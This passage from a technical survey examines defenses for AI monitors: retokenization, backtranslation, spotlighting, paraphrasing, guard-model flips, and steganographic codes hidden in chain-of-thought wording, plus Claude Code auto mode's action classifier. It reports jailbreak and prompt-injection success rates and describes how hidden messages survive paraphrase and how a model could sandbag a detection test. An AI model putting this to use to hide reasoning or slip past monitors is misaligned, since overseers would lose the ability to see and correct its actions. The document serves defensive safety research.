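Retokenization leaves every character in place and changes only where one token ends and the next begins. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and merges them into longer pieces in a fixed order, based on which pairs were most common in a large collection of text. BPE-dropout skips a random share of the merges, so the same word ends up in more and smaller pieces. In an example from Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, the word "tokenization" can reach the model in two ways:

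- Usual split: `token` + `ization`
- Alternative split: `token` + `iza` + `tion`

The 2023 researchers also tested BPE-dropout, replacing Alpaca with Falcon-7B. The table shows how often the chatbots complied with harmful requests when the tokenizer skipped 40% of merges, the best setting for Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Chatbot | Attack string, usual tokens | Attack string, 40% dropout | Request alone, usual tokens | Request alone, 40% dropout |
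|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization was much weaker than paraphrasing, and it didn't help Falcon. It also made Vicuna more willing to answer harmful requests without an attack string. On ordinary instructions, Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

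The adaptive test of this defense was weak because the search for attack strings ran with dropout off, so it used no feedback from the defended model. The researchers built the strings from single characters separated by spaces, which a tokenizer can hardly split further. With dropout on, these strings did no better than the original ones against Vicuna and Guanaco.

Geh and colleagues offer an explanation for Vicuna's lapse. Language models still understand text when its words are split into unusual tokens, though accuracy falls gradually as the split moves further from the usual one. But safety training uses the usual splits, and its effect only partly carries over to others. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model answers harmful requests, Llama 3 scored 0.023 on one standard collection with the usual tokens and 0.275 when a search chose different splits of the same text. Geh and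 colleagues also found safety classifiers vulnerable.

An outsider can usually choose the text but not how it is tokenized, so this attack is often unavailable. But a sanitizer that retokenizes text also makes its monitor read unusual token splits. If the monitor learned to recognize misconduct in normally tokenized text, random splits could lower its recall even when nobody is attacking it, though presumably by less than splits an attacker finds by search.

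### Translating the text or inferring the request behind it

Translating a text into another language and back should keep most of its meaning but few of its exact tokens. Shi and colleagues tested the first step by translating successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About 74% of the attacks became less effective, especially those that had worked best in English. Some weaker attacks became more effective, most of all in Chinese.

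Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use the word "backtranslation" for something more radical, which discards the original wording entirely:

1. A chatbot answers the user's prompt.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request produced it. If several requests fit, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The chatbot receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the system withholds the original answer too.

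The guess can be wrong, so the system calculates how likely the chatbot would be to begin its answer the same way if given the guessed request. If that likelihood is too low, the system ignores the guess and delivers the answer.

The table shows the share of attacks that each defense blocked. GCG produces senseless strings like those described above. PAP is a set of prompts that use persuasion.

| Attack | Chatbot | No defense | Paraphrasing the prompt | Backtranslation |
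|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| PAIR, static | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, adaptive | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 4% | 56% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 38% | 70% |

Backtranslation did better than paraphrasing in every row, but the scoring was lenient. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10, and Wang and colleagues counted an attack as blocked unless the answer received a 10. The test used only 50 harmful requests.

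Of the defenses in this section, backtranslation is the closest to monitoring, because it starts from a model's output. It suits moderation, where a harmful answer reveals a harmful request, but it would be much less useful for catching sabotage. If a user asks a coding agent for a payment form and the agent adds a hidden flaw, the second model would probably reconstruct only the harmless request for a payment form.

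### Marking or encoding untrusted text

Spotlighting is meant to help a model distinguish its instructions from text that it should treat only as data. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, transform the untrusted text in one of three ways. They also explain the transform in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and tell the model to obey nothing in the transformed text. Applied to a harmless sentence, the three versions look like this:

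| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Tea & cake at noon>>` |
| Datamarking | `Tea^&^cake^at^noon` |
| Encoding in Base64 | `VGVhICYgY2FrZSBhdCBub29u` |

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a version of the same simple injection, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, delimiters cut attack success roughly in half, from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and Base64 to 0%.

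Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language benchmarks. Base64 encoding did not hurt GPT-4's performance, but it badly hurt that of GPT-3.5, which made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time. The same caution may still apply here, since companies often choose small, cheap models as monitors.

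Shi and colleagues tested a form of spotlighting that inserts a special token after every eight characters of untrusted text, and varied its settings to see what mattered. They concluded that the defense works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, much as retokenization does. If so, it works for a different reason from the one its designers had in mind. They expect it to do poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. The defense also roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text, which is a large increase for a monitor that reads long transcripts.

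Spotlighting holds up badly against attackers who know about it. Nasr and colleagues defeated it more than 95% of the time with an adaptive search, and they also collected 265 successful attacks on it from human contestants.

Unlike a paraphrase, spotlighting keeps every word of the raw text, so a capable monitor can still check figures and quotations. But spotlighting is designed only to counter instructions embedded in the text. Telling the monitor not to follow those instructions doesn't help it judge whether the text's claims are true.

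### How LLM judges fared

The test closest to a monitoring setup is RobustJudge, Li and colleagues' framework for measuring attacks on LLM judges. Retokenization had the lowest attack success of the eight defenses but disrupted the judges' normal scoring. Delimiters preserved normal scoring but had higher attack success.

| Defense | Attack success | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | – |
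| Retokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Separate LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |

Delimiters had no detectable effect, since the difference between using them and using no defense was well within the variation between language pairs. Retokenization ranked last of the eight defenses on a score that gives equal weight to remaining attacks and lost function. The detector, a separate language model that screens each answer for attacks before the judge reads it, ranked first.

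The last column measures two different things, which makes the ranking less reliable. For the detector, it is the share of harmless answers that got through. For retokenization and delimiters, it is how closely the judge's scores on harmless answers matched its usual scores. A small shift in every score would worsen retokenization's result but not the detector's.

This part of the study covered only machine translation. Judging a translation depends on noticing single words, so broken tokens may do more damage there than in moderation, where the gist is often enough. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing. None of their attackers knew which defense was in place, so retokenization's 16.8% was measured only against attacks that weren't adapted to it.

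### Instructions and excuses survive a faithful paraphrase

A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any clear instruction or plausible excuse. In the earlier example of the deleted test, a paraphraser might turn "routine cleanup" into "standard tidying", and the monitor would still receive the same false explanation.

Shi and colleagues' experiments on Gemini 2.0 almost directly test this limit. An agent read a calendar invitation containing planted text meant to make it reveal the user's passport number. Of the three attack methods, Beam Search adds random tokens to the text, while Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to write ordinary sentences. In the static tests, the researchers ran each method against an undefended model and then added the defense. In the adaptive tests, the defense was there from the start. The table gives the success rate of the best attack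 text.

| Method | No defense | Paraphrasing, static | Paraphrasing, adaptive | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Actor Critic (sentences) | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| TAP (sentences) | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Paraphrasing stopped most of the random-token attacks but did much less against attacks written as sentences, and TAP got past it almost every time once it could adapt. The other two attack methods did worse against paraphrasing when they adapted than when they didn't, and Shi and colleagues suspect this is because the defended model gave the search poor feedback. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the static text instead, so the adaptive figures for these two methods understate the risk.

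Paraphrasing looked more effective in Shi and colleagues' earlier tests with Gemini 1.5, where it cut the success rate of Beam Search and Actor Critic to 1% or less and that of TAP to between 36% and 40%. Those tests were static and used email instead of calendar invitations, so part of the difference may come from the task. Even so, they advise retesting defenses on every new version of a model.

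Wang and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing blocked 84% of the nonsensical GCG strings aimed at Vicuna, but only 38% of the persuasive prompts aimed at GPT-3.5. It also blocked 80% of the attacks on Vicuna from PAIR, which writes fluent text, but only 4% once PAIR could adapt to the paraphraser.

In 2023, one reason to be optimistic about paraphrasing was that programs that search for attack strings were weak. Attackers can now use strong language models instead. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. The most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Such an attacker can write fluent text, which paraphrasing handles worst.

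### A case where paraphrasing worked on ordinary-looking text

In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) found paraphrasing surprisingly effective against injections that contain no obvious command. A language model wrote each injection to match the document around it. In a financial report, for example, the planted text might look like an analyst's comment recommending a different risk rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each document in neutral language before an agent read it. The table shows how often the agent then reached the attacker's conclusion.

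| Agent | No defense | Paraphrasing | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing helped all three agents, and they also completed more of their legitimate tasks. Llama's completion rate rose from 75% to 87%, largely because it stopped refusing harmless work. Spotlighting, which Pai implemented as warning markers around the document, helped only Claude Haiku.

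The rewriting probably wasn't faithful, which would explain why these results seem to contradict the rule that a paraphrase keeps a plausible claim. Pai notes that the paraphrased documents contained strictly less content than the originals. In one example, planted commentary calls a fund low-risk, but after the rewrite the agent gives the document's original rating of medium-high, so the rewrite had weakened or removed the planted claim. A rewrite that plays down assertive statements could also weaken or remove an agent's admission that it broke a rule.

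Each percentage also comes from only 90 trials (45 tasks, each run twice with different injections), so Claude Haiku's improvement is a drop from 13 successful attacks to 4. All the documents were synthetic. Claude Haiku was the paraphraser, one of the agents and the judge of whether attacks had succeeded. The attacks weren't designed to survive paraphrasing, and Pai leaves open whether someone could write ones that do. Some attacks still worked in the financial tasks, where between 3% and 13% succeeded after the rewrite, perhaps because firm recommendations are normal in financial writing.

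### What rewording loses

Paraphrasing is meant to keep the main point, but it may drop a seemingly minor detail that the monitor needs. The paraphrases in these invented examples would seem reasonable in most conversations.

| Raw text | Possible paraphrase | What the monitor can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| "211 of 214 tests pass. I skipped the other 3." | "Nearly all the tests pass." | The agent skipped tests |
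| "This might delete the backups, but let's go." | "The next step affects the backups." | The agent knew the risk |
| "The user wrote 'do not touch billing'." | "The user urged caution with billing." | The user had forbidden the action |
| `if amount >= limit:` | "If the amount exceeds the limit" | What happens when the two are equal |

A paraphraser may also silently correct a mistake in code or reasoning, and the monitor would then judge work the monitored model never did. Retokenization and spotlighting don't remove such details, though a monitor may read them less accurately.

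Shi and colleagues saw no drop in quality when Gemini summarized paraphrased emails. The average score was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. But they warn that paraphrasing may damage complicated or detailed text in ways their emails didn't reveal. Summaries also leave out most details, so this result is weak evidence that a monitor reading paraphrased text would still notice three skipped tests.

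The sanitizer could copy numbers, quotations and code unchanged and reword only the prose around them. That would preserve more evidence, but it would also preserve any attack placed inside a quotation.

Paraphrasing also delays the monitor, which can't start until the paraphraser has finished. Pai estimates that this takes one to two seconds per document. That may be acceptable for a nightly review of logs, but it is noticeable if a monitor must approve every action before an agent proceeds. The paraphraser also reads the raw text and might obey instructions in it. But rewording can destroy messages hidden in the choice of words, which is a separate reason to use it on a chain of thought.

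### Guard verdicts before and after paraphrasing

We found no measurements of how paraphrasing changes a monitor's verdicts on outputs that contain adversarial content. One defense from Shi and colleagues is a classifier that checks whether an agent's action fits the user's request. A manipulated agent could write text into its action that misleads the classifier, so they propose paraphrasing the action first, but they did not test this.

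In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase chatbot responses that contained no attack, then compared how six guard models rated the original and reworded versions. They counted a flip if at least one paraphrase of a response changed its rating from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

| Guard model | Flips among responses confidently rated unsafe | Flips among responses confidently rated safe |
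|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% |

Rewording often turned a confident "unsafe" verdict into "safe" and almost never did the opposite. A paraphraser in front of these guards could therefore lower recall while leaving the false-positive rate about the same, so an operator who tracked only false positives would miss the drop.

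A change of tone can change a text's safety score. In one example, Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 out of 1 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. Both sentences tell someone to keep people out, but the second sounds like a company's security policy.

The table overstates what a single paraphrase would do, because one flip in a set of paraphrases was enough to count. A flip also isn't always an error, since some original verdicts may have been wrong. Some paraphrases probably changed the meaning. The small model that wrote them also checked them, and in a separate test only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted at the basic setting were true matches. Precision rose above 90% at a much stricter setting, but that setting also rejected most of the true matches.

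Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by fine-tuning each guard to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. When the target was the paraphrases' average score, the guards became more consistent partly by rating everything safer, and they lost accuracy. A more cautious target, which usually leaned towards the less safe scores, cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark improved for five of the six guards.

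They also tried styles the guards had not seen in training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. After retraining, all six guards flipped less often from confidently unsafe to safe, but three flipped more often in the opposite direction. A company that retrained its guard this way would therefore still need to check for new false alarms.

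## Paraphrasing chains of thought to remove hidden messages

A chain of thought can read like ordinary reasoning and still carry hidden information in its wording. For example, a model that needs to remember the result of an early check could call a file "big" if the check passed and "large" if it failed, then look back at that word later. A monitor that doesn't know the code would see only a remark about a file. A choice between two equally likely words carries one bit, so ten such choices carry ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages.

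Rewording removes the bit only if the new word no longer depends on the old one.

| What the paraphraser does | What someone who knows the code can learn | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Picks "big" or "large" at random | Nothing | 0 |
| Always writes "large" | Nothing | 0 |
| Always swaps the two words | The original word, by reversing the swap | 1 |

Researchers call this encoded reasoning when the hidden information is a step in the model's own thinking, but they use the term in different ways. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) uses it for reasoning that is illegible but not disguised as innocent text. The paper compares this with hiding a given message in innocent text, and with carrying out a whole computation inside text that looks like the answer to an unrelated task. Models found the last of these hardest to learn. The other two have already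 emerged when researchers trained models against a monitor. In their work on steganography, Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model trained to get past a filter for banned characters began using look-alike characters and synonyms. Unicode normalization would reverse many of the look-alikes but none of the synonyms.

### Cleaning the monitor's copy or replacing the model's text

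A developer can show the monitor a paraphrase while the monitored model keeps its raw text. If the model recorded the result of a check by choosing "big" or "large", it can still look back at that word, so its hidden reasoning works as before. The monitor doesn't learn the result, and the paraphrase removes the odd pattern of words that might have revealed the code.

In the second approach, the model pauses after each stretch of reasoning, a paraphraser rewrites that stretch, and the model continues from the rewritten version. This prevents the model from passing the hidden bit to its later reasoning, because paraphrasing removes the bit before the model can use it. The model can still use a code within a single stretch, so shorter stretches leave less room for one.

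Interrupting a model this way can make its reasoning worse even if there is no code to remove. In exploratory tests with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. Training the model to work with a paraphraser might remove this loss of accuracy, but it might also teach the model a code that survives paraphrasing.

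A paraphrase helps the monitor read a code only if the paraphraser translates it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to translate the reasoning of another model, which had learned to use code words for heads and tails when reasoning about sequences of coin flips. They rewarded the paraphraser when an outside reader got as much from the text as the model that wrote it, and penalized it when the writing model's answer changed. The outside reader then did almost as well as the writing model. It did not improve in this way with a paraphraser trained without the first reward. The method requires problems with known answers and a model that can already read the code, so it would be difficult to apply to a code that nobody has noticed.

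### Measuring how much a text can hide

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) first showed that a code can be useful to a model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give political answers that matched the user's views. The user's biography gave only a year of birth and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year before it could guess the user's politics. Models trained to answer right away gave matching answers 54% of the time, compared with 80% for models trained to begin with one of 18 bland introductions, each standing for a different election year. Introductions chosen at random brought no improvement, so the extra words alone didn't explain the gain. Although the researchers supplied the code, the models in two of the six training runs did not learn to use it accurately.

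Since models of the time seemed unlikely to invent good codes, Roger and Greenblatt built their own from programs and prompts, and tested how well these survived paraphrasing:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the string from the paraphrase.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

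Let f be the share of answers from which the decoder recovers the whole string. If every failure produces a random wrong string, the capacity in bits per answer is:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

In the example of "big" and "large", n is 1 and the decoder is right half the time after random rewording, so the capacity is zero. If a 30-bit string gets through in one answer out of 20, the capacity is about 1.2 bits. That figure is an average, and the successful answer still delivers all 30 bits. An occasional success matters little for reasoning that depends on every step, but it could matter a great deal for a password that has to leak only once.

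Roger and Greenblatt tested six kinds of code, two of them adapted from watermarks, which shift a model's word choices so that software can later recognize its text. Several codes hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering quality. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers, the codes' capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, and only the codes that lowered quality the most exceeded 1 bit.

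The paper's main result is that at most 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte survive paraphrasing. The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,310 bytes, depending on the model and the questions, so 2 bits per answer is between 1.5 and 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Rounding up to 3 gives a reasonable limit for these fairly simple codes, but not for every possible code. Even at that rate, a 100-kilobyte chain of thought could carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters of plain text.

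Paraphrasing lowered quality more on some tasks than on others. On math problems, GPT-4 kept almost all of its advantage over GPT-3.5 even after GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's output. On AlpacaEval, which tests everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered the models' scores by 8%.

### Why the paraphraser moves second and must be weaker

In Roger and Greenblatt's setup, the developer freezes the monitored model and then trains a paraphraser to remove whatever codes the model might use. They therefore left out codes that exploit a quirk of a particular paraphraser, since training the paraphraser further could remove the quirk. In adaptive tests, the paraphraser comes first. The same is true when a company keeps training its model with the paraphraser in place, and the model may then find such quirks. Roger and Greenblatt only prompted their paraphrasers and left training them to future work, so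 their results don't show how well a trained paraphraser would do.

The paraphraser must also be unable to decode the hidden message. A model that can decode it may preserve it, either because it treats the message as part of the content or because it has the same goals as the model that wrote it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend using a weaker model as the paraphraser, and they mostly used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's text.

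A weak paraphraser can fail in other ways. The choice of a large prime number in a program might hide a message, but the paraphraser may be unable to find another suitable prime. The order of two function calls might also hide a bit, and the paraphraser may not understand the program well enough to know whether it can swap them. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing unusual choices, for example by requiring primes from a standard library. The problem could get worse as monitored models improve, because a paraphraser weak enough to trust may be too weak to preserve the quality of their work.

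A paraphraser that misses some hidden messages can let a surprising amount of information through. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each detect an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. For a 30-bit message and q = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits.

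Roger and Greenblatt added a judge that penalized suspicious answers. One encoder checked its own answers in advance and replaced any that looked suspicious with ordinary ones. It still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser without being penalized.

### Codes in the pattern of reasoning

A faithful paraphrase changes the words of a reasoning step but keeps what the step does. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, used this to hide messages in a way meant to survive paraphrasing. Each step encodes one bit by showing or not showing an agreed habit of reasoning, so a chain of thought carries about four to six bits. For comparison, they also marked the steps with set phrases. The table shows how often a decoder recovered the whole message after an ordinary paraphrase. MATH-500 contains math problems and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

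| Model | Habit, MATH-500 | Phrases, MATH-500 | Habit, GPQA | Phrases, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.6% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.6% | 77.8% | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.4% | 11.6% | 91.9% | 82.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 66.4% | 43.4% | 89.4% | 76.3% |

The code based on a habit survived paraphrasing better than the one based on set phrases in every case. But the set phrases also survived most of the time on GPQA, which suggests that the paraphraser didn't change much. In these tests, each model paraphrased its own reasoning without random sampling. Roger and Greenblatt had mostly used a weaker model and random sampling, so the results are not directly comparable.

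The choice of paraphraser had a large effect on recovery. When MiMo paraphrased the other models' math reasoning, recovery fell by 38 points for DeepSeek and rose by 29 points for Qwen. Replacing the decoder with MiMo changed recovery much less.

Zhou and May then told the paraphraser which habit carried the message and asked it to remove that habit. They tested this on GPQA with three of the models.

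| Model | Messages recovered, ordinary paraphrase | Messages recovered, strategy-aware paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 91.9% | 20.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89.4% | 19.7% |

Random guessing would recover roughly 4% or 5% of messages this short, so some hidden information still gets through. Applying Roger and Greenblatt's formula to the average message length gives a rough capacity of 3.6 to 4.3 bits per chain after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.2 to 0.9 bits after a strategy-aware one.

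That improvement depends on knowing which habit to remove, and Zhou and May tested only one. Some habits that can serve as a code, such as checking a result, are also part of good reasoning. If a paraphraser removes every sign of checking from the monitor's copy, the monitor can't detect whether the model checked its work.

Having the model answer without a chain of thought would completely close this channel for hidden messages, but it lowered accuracy by 20 to 33 points on GPQA and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500.

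### Rewriting everything or only flagged text

Paraphrasing all of a model's output takes compute and alters a lot of harmless text. Paraphrasing only what a detector flags takes less compute. *STEGOGUARD-LM* compares the two policies on 583 texts, 160 clean and 423 with a hidden message. The texts are chatbot answers, so the results apply only indirectly to chains of thought.

The messages are hidden in the choice of each token, in a few synonyms, or in invisible Unicode characters. A sanitizer strips the invisible characters, and a small language model rewrites the wording. The main comparison covers 104 answers, each with a clean version and a version encoded in each of the three ways. The detector has two settings, one more sensitive and one meant to limit false alarms to about 1%.

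| Outcome | Always applied | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages broken | 100% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Synonym messages broken | 99.0% | 69.2% | 1.0% |
| Unicode messages broken | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean answers altered | 100% | 33.7% | 1.0% |

Fixed rewriting, which gives the same result each time, broke 103 of the 104 synonym messages when it was always applied. When it was applied only to messages the cautious detector flagged, it broke just one. The detector missed the rest, so a better rewriter would not have helped with them. The Unicode sanitizer worked every time on invisible characters but left all the token-choice and synonym messages intact.

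Randomized rewriting did no better than fixed rewriting. It broke all the token-choice messages but failed in 10 of 312 attempts on synonym messages (3.2%, compared with 1.0% for fixed rewriting). Random variation might help more against an attacker who learns how the rewriter behaves, but the attackers in this study could only choose from a prepared list of codes.

A message counted as broken if even one bit was wrong, which is a lenient test of the defense when a message has one bit per token. However, little information seems to have survived in those messages. After fixed rewriting, the decoder was right 49.6% of the time on them, about the same as chance.

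The table shows how many clean answers changed, but not how badly. In a follow-up with 48 clean answers, the sensitive detector sent 16 for rewriting. The rewritten answers averaged 0.96 on an automated similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, and the lowest scored 0.90. These scores don't show whether the rewrites kept every number and condition, and the same model did both the rewriting and the scoring.

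These results favor rewriting all of the reasoning when the concern is encoded messages, because the encoding is meant to look ordinary and a detector is likely to miss it. Rewriting may also be more acceptable for reasoning that users never read than for the answers they receive, as long as the monitored model can still work from the rewritten text.

### Testing whether a model relies on a code

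If a model doesn't use a code, its developer has less reason to paraphrase its reasoning. Roger tested for codes with a method known as paraphrase-and-distill, in which distilling means training one model to imitate another's reasoning:

1. Collect 10,000 correct chains of thought on math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standardized style.
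3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model, which has not had the later reasoning training, on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If the originals contain a useful code that the paraphrases lack, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. The difference was only about 1.4 percentage points, judging by a calculation Roger gave later. Copies trained to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered and extra text alone did not replace it.

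Anthropic later used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anwar and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has a section on ruling out encoded content in extended thinking, the company's term for chain of thought. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no other leading AI company had publicly reported an evaluation for encoded reasoning.

They object that a null result, in which the two copies perform equally well, has several possible explanations. The model may have no code, or the paraphraser may have failed to remove it, so that both copies learned it. The base model may also have been unable to learn it from either set of texts. A difference between the copies is ambiguous too, because the paraphraser may have removed legitimate reasoning.

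To show that a paraphraser can fail, Anwar and colleagues planted six simple codes in summaries of loan applications. In this artificial task, the applicant's nationality decides whether the loan is approved, but the summary must not mention it. A model that reads only the financial details can be right about 70% of the time, while a model that knew the code was right every time. The researchers then paraphrased the summaries with two prompts, a mild one adapted from Roger's and an aggressive one written to disrupt hidden codes. The table shows how often the model that knew the code was still right.

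| Where the code was | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discusses | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable slant | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase fully disrupted only one code. The aggressive paraphrase disrupted codes in formatting and wording much more, but hardly affected codes in the text's meaning. Even the 38% accuracy doesn't prove complete removal, since a reader who reversed every answer would be right 62% of the time.

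An automated judge found that the aggressive paraphrase also damaged the facts in 16% of sampled summaries, compared with 3% for the mild version. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, so a monitor reading it would be judging a monthly figure that wasn't in the original.

These experiments show that paraphrase-and-distill can miss a code, but they don't show that it missed one in Claude. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes, and codes that arise during training may be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for selective emphasis than math solutions do, although a math solution could still carry information in which method it tries first.

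Roger had already answered a similar objection in the comments on the 2025 post. He expected the paraphrases to have removed at least 20% of any code in the syntax, because they looked fairly standardized and random sampling varied their wording. If so, the code contributed at most five times the measured difference in accuracy, or about 7 points, while reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50. A measured difference of 5 points on a future model would be much more worrying, because the code could then be contributing up to 25 points.

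If the 20% estimate is right, this answer works for codes in wording and formatting, but not for codes in the meaning, which a paraphrase may leave intact. Roger acknowledged that paraphrasing would miss such codes and guessed that current models used them as little as they used codes in syntax. Roger called the calculation a rough sketch, and it also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code removed.

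### Comparing readers who do and don't know the code

Anwar and colleagues propose to look for codes with their steganographic gap, which compares how much a text helps a Receiver who knows the code and a Sentinel who doesn't. The Receiver may be the monitored model itself. If reading the text raises the Receiver's accuracy by I_R and the Sentinel's by I_S, the normalized gap is:

Gap = 1 − I_S/I_R

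The gap is 0 when the Sentinel gains as much as the Receiver and 1 when the Sentinel gains nothing. In one version of the coin-flip task, reading the coded text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by about 4, for a gap of 0.92.

On the loan summaries, the Receiver was right every time, while the Sentinel was right between 48% and 74% of the time. Comparing their accuracy therefore revealed all six codes, including the two that survived both paraphrases.

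A large gap can reflect an unfamiliar writing style rather than a powerful code. The code in the headings came with a style of summary that the Sentinel wasn't trained on, and the Sentinel's accuracy fell to 48%. When the researchers prompted it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing thus helped the Sentinel, which hadn't learned the code, by putting the text into a familiar form.

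The comparison can miss hidden information. The tester has to choose a task that the hidden information affects, or the gap may be close to zero even when there is a code. A model that recognizes the test could deliberately do badly as the Receiver. The method also misses information that a model stores and doesn't use until after the test.

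## Withholding the model's reasoning and tool outputs from an action monitor

A faithful paraphrase of a model's reasoning keeps any plausible excuses in it, so a developer worried about them may prefer to withhold the reasoning from the monitor. Anthropic did this for auto mode, a setting it introduced in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code.

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands or changes files. Users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, monitors the agent and decides in the user's place whether to block an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent asks software to carry out. Claude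 Code withholds the agent's own prose and the tools' outputs from the classifier. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### One command through both stages

One example from Anthropic's log of internal incidents begins with a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. In auto mode, the command would go through these steps:

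1. Claude Code checks whether the action needs review. It lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder through without consulting the classifier. A deletion on a shared server gets no such exemption.
2. Claude Code assembles the classifier's input. It keeps the user's request and the commands. It removes Claude's messages, the descriptions Claude attached to its tool calls, and the list of branches that the server returned.
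3. In stage 1, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it saw no problem, the command would run immediately.
4. Since stage 1 flags the deletion, the classifier reads the same input again in stage 2 and reasons before it decides. It goes through the block rules, the exceptions and the user's request. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the classifier blocks it.
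5. Claude receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

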